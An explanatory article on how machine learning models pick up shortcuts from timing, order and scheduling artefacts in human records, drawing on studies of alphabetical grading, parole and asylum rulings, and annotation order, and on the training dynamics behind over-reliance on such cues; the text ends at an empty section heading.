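# Shortcut Learning from Timing, Order and Scheduling Artefacts in Human Records

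## What is a shortcut learned from human records?

Shortcut learning happens when a model predicts from a pattern that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Suppose a university trains a model on old coursework grades, and the model learns to predict a slightly lower grade for a student named Zhu than for one named Adams. A surname doesn't affect the quality of an essay, but the grading software lists submissions by surname, and graders give lower scores as they work down the list. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) documented this pattern in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*.

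The initial helps the model only because of how the graders organised their work. Most records of human work carry similar traces. Besides what people decided, clicked or wrote, they include the hour at which it happened, the case's place in a queue, the scanner and the priority flag. These are process variables, facts about how people handled a case. An artefact is a regularity that comes from how people produced the record rather than from what the record describes. A shortcut is an input pattern that a model relies on because it helps prediction in the training data, but that stops helping when conditions change. An artefact in the records becomes a shortcut only if a model relies on it. The surname initial is a proxy, an input that reveals another variable. Here that variable is sequence position, an item's place in the order in which people handled the items.

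### Records, labels and scores

A training record pairs a description of a case with an outcome. The parts of the description are the features (the essay's text, the course, the student's name), and the outcome is the label (the grade). Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Deployment means using the trained model on new cases, where patterns in the training data may no longer hold.

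Before deployment, developers usually test the model on a random part of the records that they kept out of training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on the surname initial, because the held-back essays went through the same software and the same graders in the same alphabetical order.

The label may also differ from the right answer. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for what decision-makers care about, such as medical need or job performance, and Y for what the database records in its place, such as the cost of care or a supervisor's review. A model trains on Y. For the essays, Y* is the grade the work deserved and Y is the grade somebody entered, perhaps after reading forty others. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) make the same point about brain scans. A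 model trained on radiologists' hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to draw outlines as the radiologists did, even where those outlines don't match the tumour's actual edge.

A common measure of how well a model predicts yes-or-no labels is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.80 gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it four times in five. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a model that reads the blood results and a model that reads their time stamp could have the same AUROC.

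### Correlation and cause

Two variables correlate when a change in one tends to go with a change in the other. The relation is causal, on a widely held view, if altering one by hand would alter the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate the difference with the moon. The phase of the moon drives the range of the tides and also the brightness of the night, so tides and brightness correlate, yet changing the tide would not change the light. In a causal diagram, where an arrow means "causes", this is:

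tidal range ← phase of the moon → brightness of the night

A common cause of the shortcut feature and the label is a confounder. Machine learning papers often use that word for the shortcut feature itself, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against. A non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. The brightness of the night predicts the tides fairly well because the moon affects both, and it will keep doing so as long as the moon's orbit stays the same. Correlations that depend on schedules and office routines are less reliable because those change more easily.

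To find the direction of causation between an image and its label, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had altered the image beforehand. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" would have been, because the dermatologist looks at the image, but a laboratory result from the tissue itself would not.

### The formal definition

A core feature is an input that is relevant to the right answer and keeps the same relation to it when working practices change. A shortcut relies on a spurious feature, which in training provides information about the outcome beyond what the core feature provides, but in deployment adds none.

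Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) put this into symbols in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a study of models that pick the best optimisation algorithm for a given problem. They split the input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and call the target y. The two conditions are:

- in training, z_spurious is **not** independent of y given z_core;
- in deployment, z_spurious **is** independent of y given z_core.

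"Given z_core" means comparing only cases that have the same core feature. Among essays of the same quality in the old records, those by students near the end of the alphabet have a slightly lower average grade than those by students near the beginning, so the initial helps predict the grade. If the university then shuffles the submissions before grading, the two averages coincide and the initial no longer helps. The strength of the correlation in training does not matter, because, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

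The conditions describe the data, whereas shortcut learning means that the model's predictions depend on the spurious part. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) express the corresponding ideal for a robot choosing an action a as P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), where u might be an object's shape and position and v the texture of the background behind it. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) set a stricter requirement, that the prediction for each case stay the same when only the irrelevant thing changes. For example, replacing Zhu's name with Adams's on Zhu's essay should not change the predicted grade.

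The experiment by Tanaka and colleagues is a clear example because they could change the spurious part of the input without changing the right answer. Their model predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a test problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values unevenly does not change how the algorithms behave. After the stretching, the model's R², a measure of how much of the variation in the outcome its predictions capture, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 before and after, so the first model looked far better on the ordinary test. The experiment also shows a weakness of the definition, because real inputs do not divide neatly into spurious and valid parts. The features that the stretching changed also held some information that remained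 valid.

"Spurious" has looser meanings too. Bell and Wang surveyed machine learning papers and found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious when it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, no human would use it, or using it did harm. The definition above falls under failure on new data.

### Where the idea comes from

Shortcut learning was recognised long before the term became common. Psychologists knew it from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them, and computer scientists had written about "dataset bias". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought these ideas together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network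 is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify the shapes by position. It does well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere.

Most of their examples, as they acknowledge, come from images, where the artefact is usually something in the picture, like the grass behind a cow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world (cows do stand on grass) from those introduced by data collection (a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds). Timing and scheduling artefacts don't fit neatly into this division, because a queue, for example, both exists in the world and is part of how the record was made. For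 human records it is more useful to ask how the process variable became connected with the label, which can happen in at least three ways.

### Three routes from process to label

**The process distorts the decision.** This is what happens to the essays:

surname initial → sequence position → recorded grade ← quality of the essay

Two arrows meet at the recorded grade, and only one of them starts from something that ought to count. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much of such a distortion a model takes over. Their distortion concerned gender, but the algebra carries across. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores (on a scale from 4 to 20) as the truth, and then deliberately spoiled them, adding b points on average to each man's score and taking b points on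 average from each woman's. Now present the same application once as a man's and once as a woman's. For a model that predicts the spoiled scores as well as its inputs allow, the average difference between the two predictions is

difference under the true scores + 2b × r

where r is how much the switch raises the probability, judged from those inputs, that the applicant is a man. The formula assumes that the distortion depends on gender alone. Although the researchers had left the gender field out, r came to 0.91, and a model that guessed gender from the text of the applications reached an AUROC of 0.996. With b at one point, then, a two-point distortion in the labels adds about 1.8 points to the difference between the model's predictions.

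For the essays, r corresponds to how well the inputs predict an essay's position in the grading sequence. Surnames predict position well when essays are graded alphabetically, but shuffling the essays removes that relationship.

It is strictly wrong to call the initial or the sequence position "non-causal" here, because moving an essay to the top of the pile raises its expected recorded grade (Y in Guerdan's notation). Position does not affect the grade the essay deserved (Y*), and it is not a reason for giving a grade. This is a problem for the formal definition, because if the university keeps grading alphabetically and checks the model against its graders' marks, the initial keeps improving the model's predictions and no failure appears. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, suggest asking whether the causal path would still exist in a deployment without the bias. The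 alphabetical path would not, so it fails this test even if the university never changes its software.

**The process reveals what somebody already suspected.** A clinician who fears an infection sends blood to the laboratory:

test request ← clinician's suspicion ← illness → confirmed diagnosis

A model that sees the test request can predict the diagnosis without using the result. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists this among the biases of hospital data, noting that clinicians often request tests because they suspect something and that they test more often as disease becomes more severe. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, grouped by the grade of physical health that anaesthetists assign. Gravely ill patients (class 4) had about five times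 as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1).

Here "non-causal" means that the request is a consequence of the illness, so cancelling it would not make anyone healthier. The request is informative because the clinician drew on information the model may never have, such as the patient's colour or a remark from a relative. It stops being informative if the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, and it is absent if the model must predict before the clinician has formed a view. Training on information that would not yet exist when the model makes a real prediction is called label leakage.

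A complication arises when the label depends on the test. Castro and colleagues note that dermatologists send patients for biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsy-confirmed cases leaves out everyone whose lesions did not look suspicious. A biopsy request can therefore cause a melanoma to be recorded, although it cannot cause the disease itself.

**The nature of the case decides the slot.** Suppose a hospital puts its most difficult operations first on the morning list. Early operations will then have more complications, whatever the surgeons' state of alertness:

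time slot ← difficulty of the operation → complications

In a non-causal shortcut, an operation's time slot and its outcome share a cause, and neither affects the other. Moving the operation to the afternoon would therefore not change its risk. Jones and colleagues describe a related case in ultrasound, where regions with different referral policies send patients for scanning at different stages of a disease. The marks that a region's scanner leaves on the image then correlate with how the disease looks there, so a model that uses them will not generalise to a place with a different policy.

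The slot helps the model only because the other inputs don't fully capture the operation's difficulty. Isley and colleagues found a similar effect in their unspoiled data. Even with the true scores as labels, their text-based model rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower on average (with a margin of 0.56). The difference almost disappeared in models that also had fuller information about applicants' past performance. Isley and colleagues attribute it to gender standing in for information that the text representation missed. Describing the case better should likewise weaken a shortcut that rests on suspicion, at least where the label is the illness itself. Better descriptions don't correct a distorted label, because even a complete description of an essay doesn't include its position in the pile.

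One process variable can take all three routes at once. When a blood test is done at three in the morning, the doctor on duty may be tired and misjudge the result, staff wake a patient for blood only if they are worried, and patients who come in at that hour tend to be emergencies. In the records, these appear as a single correlation between the hour and the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues show with pairs of medical examples that a harmless and a harmful causal structure can be indistinguishable from the data alone. Separating the three routes therefore requires knowledge of how the ward works, or a case where someone changed the hour of the test but kept the patients the same.

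## How do order and time of day get into the decisions people record?

The best-known evidence that a case's place in the day can affect its outcome comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks, which split the day into three sessions. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the meal.

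About four in five of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for a change in conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. Almost half of the rejections were postponements, which Danziger and colleagues counted as rejections because they left the prisoner's situation unchanged.

They tentatively suggest that each ruling tires the judge a little, and that a tired judge prefers the easier choice of leaving things as they are. In support, they note that favourable rulings took longer on average than unfavourable ones (7.37 minutes against 5.21) and had written verdicts almost twice as long. However, they didn't measure the judges' fatigue, and they couldn't separate the effect of rest from that of food because every break included a meal.

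If Danziger and colleagues are right, the slot distorts the decision, as the alphabetical queue does with the essays. The same curve would appear if weaker cases came later, but they gave several reasons to doubt that this happened. The judge chose when to break but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in. The order of cases depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers couldn't follow the hearings from their waiting room. The pattern also remained after a regression adjusted for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and the existence of a rehabilitation plan. The boards don't seem to have known about the pattern. Of 16 members who answered a survey, 15 thought the order made no difference, and one thought a prisoner's chances improved during a session.

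The size of the drop depends partly on how much of each session the graph includes. Sessions before a break ranged from 2 to 28 cases, so few of them reached the later positions, and the published curve leaves out the last 5% of each session. Danziger and colleagues report that the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when only the first 80% of each session is included.

### Prisoners without lawyers

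Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed participants in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

At these rates, the order of cases alone could produce a falling curve. Suppose a board hears 300 cases. Of the 200 prisoners with a lawyer, 35%, or 70, succeed. Of the 100 without one, 15 succeed. If the board hears everyone without a lawyer last, the success rate falls from 35% in the early slots to 15% in the late ones, although no judge ruled differently because of the hour. If the board shuffles the cases, the same 85 prisoners succeed, but every slot averages 85/300, or 28.3%.

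Suppose somebody trains a model on the unshuffled rulings, with a column for the slot but none for lawyers. It learns to predict 15% for late cases, which is right as long as the board keeps ordering cases the same way. After a shuffle, it still predicts 15% for a prisoner who has a lawyer but is heard late, and whose real chance is 35%. If the data had included a column for lawyers, the slot would not have improved the predictions.

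At the rates in this example, a slot with only prisoners without lawyers would fall 20 points below a slot with none, so the objection can explain only part of the parole curve's fall of about 65 points. Danziger and colleagues showed in their reply that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for lawyers. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they did not say whether the trend was still as steep. It adds that adjusting for a characteristic may not remove all of its influence when the data record it only in rough categories, as they do with the severity of a crime.

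### Long cases at the end of a session

Glöckner's own objection would hold even if the cases came in random order. He simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake:

1. He generated 10,000 cases in random order and gave each a 36% chance of being one that deserves a favourable ruling. That was the overall rate in the parole data.
2. He gave each case a length. The average was 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for unfavourable ones, as in the real hearings, with some random variation around each.
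3. The judge takes the cases in turn for up to 60 minutes. If the next case would run past the hour, the judge stops, and that case becomes the first of the next session.
4. He calculated the share of favourable rulings at each sequence position, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

The resulting curve starts at about 45% and falls towards zero. It falls because long cases don't fit into short gaps. With 15 minutes left, the judge can start almost any case. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases still fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases are 36% of the total, so only about 13% of the cases that still fit are favourable (0.36 × 0.12 = 0.043, against 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.294 for the unfavourable ones). The cases that didn't fit open the next session, which raises the rate at its start.

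In a causal diagram, the simulation looks like this:

ruling ← merits of the case → length of the hearing → sequence position

As with the difficult operations on the morning list, moving a case to another slot would not change its outcome. This can happen without anyone scheduling the strong cases early.

The simulated judge has to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about it in advance. Glöckner answers that a rough cue would be enough, such as the amount of paper in the file or the presence of a lawyer. He also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops once a case has run past the hour, and the decline disappeared. It came back, at about 15 points, when he let successive rulings correlate slightly and dropped the last 5% of each session, as the published graph had. A case that runs past the hour tends to be long,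 and therefore to end in a favourable ruling, and cutting off the end of the session often removes it.

Glöckner doesn't think this accounts for everything. He estimates that it would explain a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points if the judges had limited foresight. It cannot easily explain why the judges started the day with 65% favourable rulings, since a case they put off would rarely have come back first thing the next morning. But he also doubts that fatigue could have such a large effect. A drop from 65% to 5% divides the odds of success by 35. An experiment on mental depletion, run by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, found practically no effect. Laboratory tasks are milder than a day of parole hearings, so this comparison makes it less likely that fatigue is the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

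### A second set of parole rulings

Glöckner could not test his account on the original data because its suppliers did not allow the researchers to share it. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, have since collected 804 further rulings from the same setting. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study. The team kept the cases at the ends of sessions, and the share of prisoners who got parole fell from 60% to around 30%, which is still a large drop but about half the original one.

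Meier and colleagues addressed both objections. They analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and also reweighted the data. They concluded that lawyers did not explain the decline. Eleven other case characteristics did not vary with sequence position. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little evidence that the decline was mainly caused by judges aiming for a certain session length.

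It is still unclear what determined the order of the cases. According to the 2011 study, the order depended on when the lawyers arrived. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order at random, though traffic sometimes delayed the vans from the prisons. The people Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed said that prisoners without lawyers went last. These accounts can't all be complete. The even spread of characteristics in the new data suggests that the order was close to random, but those characteristics come only from the case files, which don't include what people said at the hearings.

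Sequence position probably did affect these rulings, but by less than the famous curve suggests. It is unclear whether the reason was tiredness, hunger or mood. Meier and colleagues can estimate how early release affects prisoners without knowing the reason, because they treat a prisoner's place in the sequence as random. They estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of parole lowers the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. This estimate depends on prisoners heard early and late being otherwise alike, which critics of the 2011 study disputed.

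### Essays graded from A to Z

With university grading it is much easier to find out how the work was arranged, because the software stores a time stamp for every grade. Pei and colleagues started with 30 million human-graded submissions from 2014 to 2022. They removed very small and very large classes, pass/fail tasks and work that graders had rushed through in under five seconds apiece, which left about 10 million. From the time stamps they worked out each submission's position in its grader's queue. They then used a regression that adjusted for the grader and for the student's background and other grades. Submissions in about the 50th to 60th positions scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the first ten. (A standard deviation here is the typical spread of scores on one assignment.)

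In alphabetical grading, students whose surnames begin with A have an average position of 8 in the queue, and those with Z an average of 40. Pei and colleagues measured the effect on grades by comparing alphabetical grading with grading in no clear order. About 40% of the queues followed the alphabet closely and about 20% hardly at all. According to *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (UMSI News, 2024), the University of Michigan School of Information's account of the work, alphabetical grading raised the grades of students with surnames from A to E by 0.3 points out of 100 and lowered those of students at the end of the alphabet by 0.3, a gap of 0.6 points. The gap was reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A.

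The reversal is the best evidence that a student's place in the queue causes the gap. If surnames only correlated with some difference between students, such as family background, grading in reverse alphabetical order would not reverse the gap. Grades also fell along the queue when graders worked in no clear order, and when Pei and colleagues removed the latest tenth of submissions, which tend to be weaker.

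The text of the paper gives the loss for students with surnames from U to Z as 0.15 standard deviations, but its regression results give 0.017, so the text seems to contain a misplaced decimal point. The smaller figure fits the rest of the data. Many classes are small, and a quarter of the U to Z submissions were still among the first ten that a grader read, compared with two thirds of the A to E submissions. Weighting the penalty at each stage of the queue by the share of each group's submissions graded at that stage gives a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups, close to the 0.033 implied by the regression.

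In the raw averages, students with surnames from U to Z have the highest scores. They also do slightly better than the others when graders work in no clear order, so alphabetical grading reduces their lead. What a model learns about the initial therefore depends on its other inputs. A model that can judge the quality of the essay may learn the penalty for late surnames, but one that has only the surname might predict a slightly higher grade for Zhu than for Adams, and a check for bias against late surnames would find none.

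Submissions graded later also drew more regrade requests, even among students with similar scores. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign that graders become less accurate as well as stricter. That evidence is weaker, because they date each grade by its last change. A grade changed after a complaint therefore moves to the end of the grading order, which alone could link complaints to late positions.

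All the data come from one university. The paper was a 2024 draft, under revision at the journal *Management Science*, when the public broadcaster KQED reported on it.

### Labels made for training

The idea for the grading study came partly from machine learning. Pei had noticed that people who label training data also work through long, tedious sequences, but usually in random order. Shuffling keeps the same items from always coming last, but it doesn't stop the labellers from changing as they go. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgements changed with the order of the items. In hate-speech tasks, they applied the label less often to later items.

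How this affects a model depends on the order in which annotators see the posts. If each annotator gets a different random sequence, a post's position is unrelated to its wording. The training data then has somewhat too few hate-speech labels, but the shortage is spread over all kinds of posts, so the model has no shortcut to learn. If everyone works through the same file sorted by date, posts about the most recent events always come late. Annotators then label those posts as hate speech less often, and a model could learn to treat the vocabulary of those events as a sign that a post is harmless.

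In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) followed such effects through to trained models. They randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task that involved judging tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Some annotators answered both questions about a tweet together, for example, while others went through all the tweets for one question and then again for the other. The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text, on the labels from each version. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech or offensive language differed considerably between versions, as did the models' accuracy and predictions. Because the annotators were assigned at random, the versions must have caused these differences. But the versions differed in layout as well as question order, so the result doesn't show how much of the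 effect on the models came from an item's position.

### Predicting asylum rulings

Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, trained a random forest on 492,903 American asylum hearings and looked at which features it used. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that each sort the cases by one feature after another and then vote on the outcome. A feature's weight is its share of the total improvement from this sorting. The case's order in the day had a weight of 0.002, while features that describe trends, such as how a judge had been ruling lately, had a combined weight of 0.49.

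The slot could have affected the rulings even if it did not improve the model's accuracy. Suppose judges grant asylum to 30% of applicants early in the morning and to 40% just before lunch. A model that has to answer yes or no does best by answering no at both times, so knowing the slot would not make it right more often, even though applicants in the later slot are ten percentage points more likely to be granted asylum. Features can also share information. If the data include both the hour and the case's order in the day, some trees will use one and some the other, so each will look less important than it would alone.

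A high weight doesn't show a cause either. In the example of the 300 parole cases, the slot has no effect on the decisions, but a forest given only the slot would still put all the weight on it.

Grant rates in the asylum courts rose before lunch, whereas favourable rulings in the parole hearings became rarer as a meal approached. Meier and colleagues discuss work by Plonsky and colleagues (2019), who likewise found that asylum judges were less likely to grant the earlier applications of the day. Meier and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the kind of decision, the judges or the number of cases. A model that learned from the parole hearings to predict refusal late in a session would get the direction of the effect wrong in an asylum court.

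The trend features are harder to interpret because past rulings can predict the next one for several reasons. The simplest is that some judges grant more applications than others. Suppose two judges have equal caseloads, one grants 20% of applications and the other 60%, and neither pays any attention to the previous case. The chance of a grant is then 50% after a grant and 33% after a refusal, because a grant makes it more likely that the lenient judge is sitting. The previous ruling therefore helps a model that isn't given the judge's identity to predict the next ruling, even though one doesn't influence the other. Similar cases that come up together, such as applications from several people who fled the same war, would have the same effect.

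The previous ruling may also have a real influence on the next one. Correlation between successive items in a sequence is called autocorrelation, and studies of judges have found it in both directions. Danziger and colleagues found that parole judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one, even after adjusting for the judge. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found the reverse among asylum judges, who were slightly less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due, as when a roulette player bets on red after several blacks. A judge with this belief may grow suspicious after several grants in a row and refuse an applicant who would otherwise have succeeded.

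Both patterns can exist in the same records. If the two judges in the example each became a few percentage points less likely to grant an application right after granting one, the raw correlation would still be positive, because the difference between the judges is so much larger. A model trained without the judge's identity would learn the positive correlation and predict a better chance for an applicant who follows a successful one, even though the judge's habit makes that chance slightly worse.

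*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on about half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes that if a model can predict the outcome before the judge has heard the case, this may be a sign that the judge is indifferent to the facts. This sign can mislead, because some of the information available before the hearing, like the applicant's nationality, can be relevant to the claim. Predicting a judge's decision is also different from advising the judge, because a trend that improves the prediction may be a poor reason for a ruling.

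Chen and Eagel's trend features also introduced label leakage, because some of them used decisions made after the hearing in question. The model was right in 82% of cases by 2013, and its accuracy averaged 79% without the forward-looking features. Because only the second figure is an average over the period, the difference between them does not show exactly how much the leak contributed, but most of the model's accuracy evidently did not depend on it.

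## Why does a model learn such a regularity?

Training rewards a model only for matching the labels, so any input that helps predict them is useful, even if it has no causal connection with the outcome.

Suppose a repair shop wants to predict which phones are faulty, and half of them are. A battery reading, the core cue, matches the phone's true condition 80% of the time. The receptionist hears the customers' complaints and books most of the phones that seem faulty for the afternoon. As a result, guessing "faulty" for afternoon appointments and "not faulty" for morning ones is right 90% of the time. Among phones in the same condition, the battery reading and the appointment time are unrelated.

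The best predictor combines the cues by multiplying odds. A bad reading multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an afternoon slot by 0.9/0.1 = 9. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

score = ± ln 4 ± ln 9 = ± 1.39 ± 2.20

Each sign is plus if the cue points to a fault and minus if it doesn't, and a positive total means "faulty". Because 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the slot wins whenever the cues disagree. Now suppose the shop starts booking phones at random:

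| | Share of phones before | Correct before | Share of phones after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 74% | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| Cues disagree | 26% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| All phones | 100% | 90% | 100% | 50% |

The battery reading alone would have been right 80% of the time before and after the change. When the cues disagree, the predictor still gives its answer a 69% chance of being right, although that answer is now right only 20% of the time.

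The learning algorithm worked correctly here, since no other use of the two cues would have done better on the old records. The result is the same whichever of the three routes connected the slot with the label. If the slot had agreed with the condition only 70% of the time, its weight would have been ln(7/3) = 0.85. The model would then have followed the battery reading whenever the two cues disagreed, and random booking would not have reduced its accuracy. An ideal predictor thus relies on an artefact only as much as its predictive value justifies, whereas neural networks often rely on it more.

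### Simple patterns first

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure tends to find simple patterns and neglect complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias is, using artificial data in which they controlled how simple and how reliable each feature was.

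The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two classes along it. In one dataset, a single cut on the first feature classified 95% of cases correctly. Each of the other 49 features could classify every case, but needed six cuts because the classes alternated along it in seven bands. The networks scored about 95% on new cases. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values among the cases, while the complex features made no difference to the predictions. Yet networks of the same size reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. The networks trained with it scored at least 98% on the training data, presumably because they had memorised many of the cases it misclassified.

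Shah and colleagues found the same preference in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle both indicated the class, and a network given only the vehicles reached 95% accuracy, but networks given both used only the digit. These datasets are much tidier than real records, and the researchers conjecture that their results apply more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined the bias more generally and showed that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

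Process variables are often simpler than core features. A queue position is one number, whereas the quality of an essay depends on how thousands of words fit together. But a process variable's simplicity depends on how it is recorded. The decline in favourable parole rulings is a single slope when plotted against a case's position in the session, but when plotted against clock time it is a sawtooth that shifts from day to day with the judge's breaks, which is much harder to learn.

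*Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn the average difference between classes and only later the finer statistical structure. Language models likewise first learn how common each word is, and soon after learn which word tends to follow which. The paper also suggests that networks may favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent. Whether networks favour simple patterns or frequent ones, those trained on records of human work would favour process variables, because every case has a time stamp but few cases share any particular symptom.

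### How one feature slows the learning of another

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace part of the problem to the loss, the formula for the error that training reduces. For yes-or-no labels this is usually the logistic loss. With two features it is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here y is the label (+1 or −1) and s is the model's score. For each case, gradient descent changes a weight wⱼ in proportion to

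y × xⱼ × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Both weights share the factor 1 − p. Once one feature has brought p close to 1, neither weight changes much any more, even if the model has barely learned the other feature.

Suppose both features always point to the correct label, but x₁ is ±3 and x₂ is ±1. If the weights start at zero, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, and since x₁ is also three times as large, its contribution to the score grows nine times as fast. When the model is 99% confident, the score is 4.6, of which x₁ supplies 4.14 and x₂ only 0.46. Using x₂ alone, the model would give the correct label a probability of 61%, compared with 90% if it had trained on x₂ alone for the same length of time. If x₁ later points to the wrong label, the model will misclassify every case, even though x₂ is still always right.

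Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks with two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples. In that setting, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" and showed that features present in many examples slow the learning of rarer ones.

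A shortcut that sometimes fails causes less starvation. In the repair shop, 1 − p stays large for many of the phones whose slot misleads, and those phones keep increasing the weight on the battery reading. The weights of a simple two-weight model therefore still reach 1.39 and 2.20. But a large network can memorise the exceptions, which then no longer push it towards the core cue.

Another experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues closely resembles the repair shop. Networks had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while a network that saw only grey images scored about 73% on both. Colour was the better cue in training,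 so this large drop is not in itself evidence of starvation. An ideal predictor that followed colour whenever it disagreed with shape would have scored 10% on the test.

Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is better evidence of over-reliance. The network had to recognise blond hair, which the picture shows directly, but few of the blond people in the training data were men. It classified 94.6% of all test pictures correctly, but only 40.4% of those of blond men. With a different penalty term in the loss, accuracy for blond men rose to 83.2%, so the pictures contained enough information to do much better.

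### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue's predictivity is how well it predicts the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Their core feature predicted the class 90% of the time. The shortcut was usually less predictive, but they made it more available by multiplying its values. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance can be optimal, as it was in the repair shop.

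When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its values were scaled up 64 times relative to the core feature's, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. This over-reliance grew with the number of layers. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer network mathematically. It responds more to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and μ, where μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. In theory, then, the network responds more to the less reliable feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation uses several approximations, so the threshold shouldn't be taken literally.

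Their notion of scale includes repetition as well as size, and work records have plenty of both. A time stamp stored in seconds has a far larger range than a blood value between 0 and 10. A night shift may show up repeatedly, in the hour, the staff names, the ward and the request number. Developers commonly rescale their columns, which corrects for the size of the values but not for the repetition.

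Networks showed the same bias with photographs of water birds and land birds, relying on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour, the networks became better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings.

### When the artefact averages out

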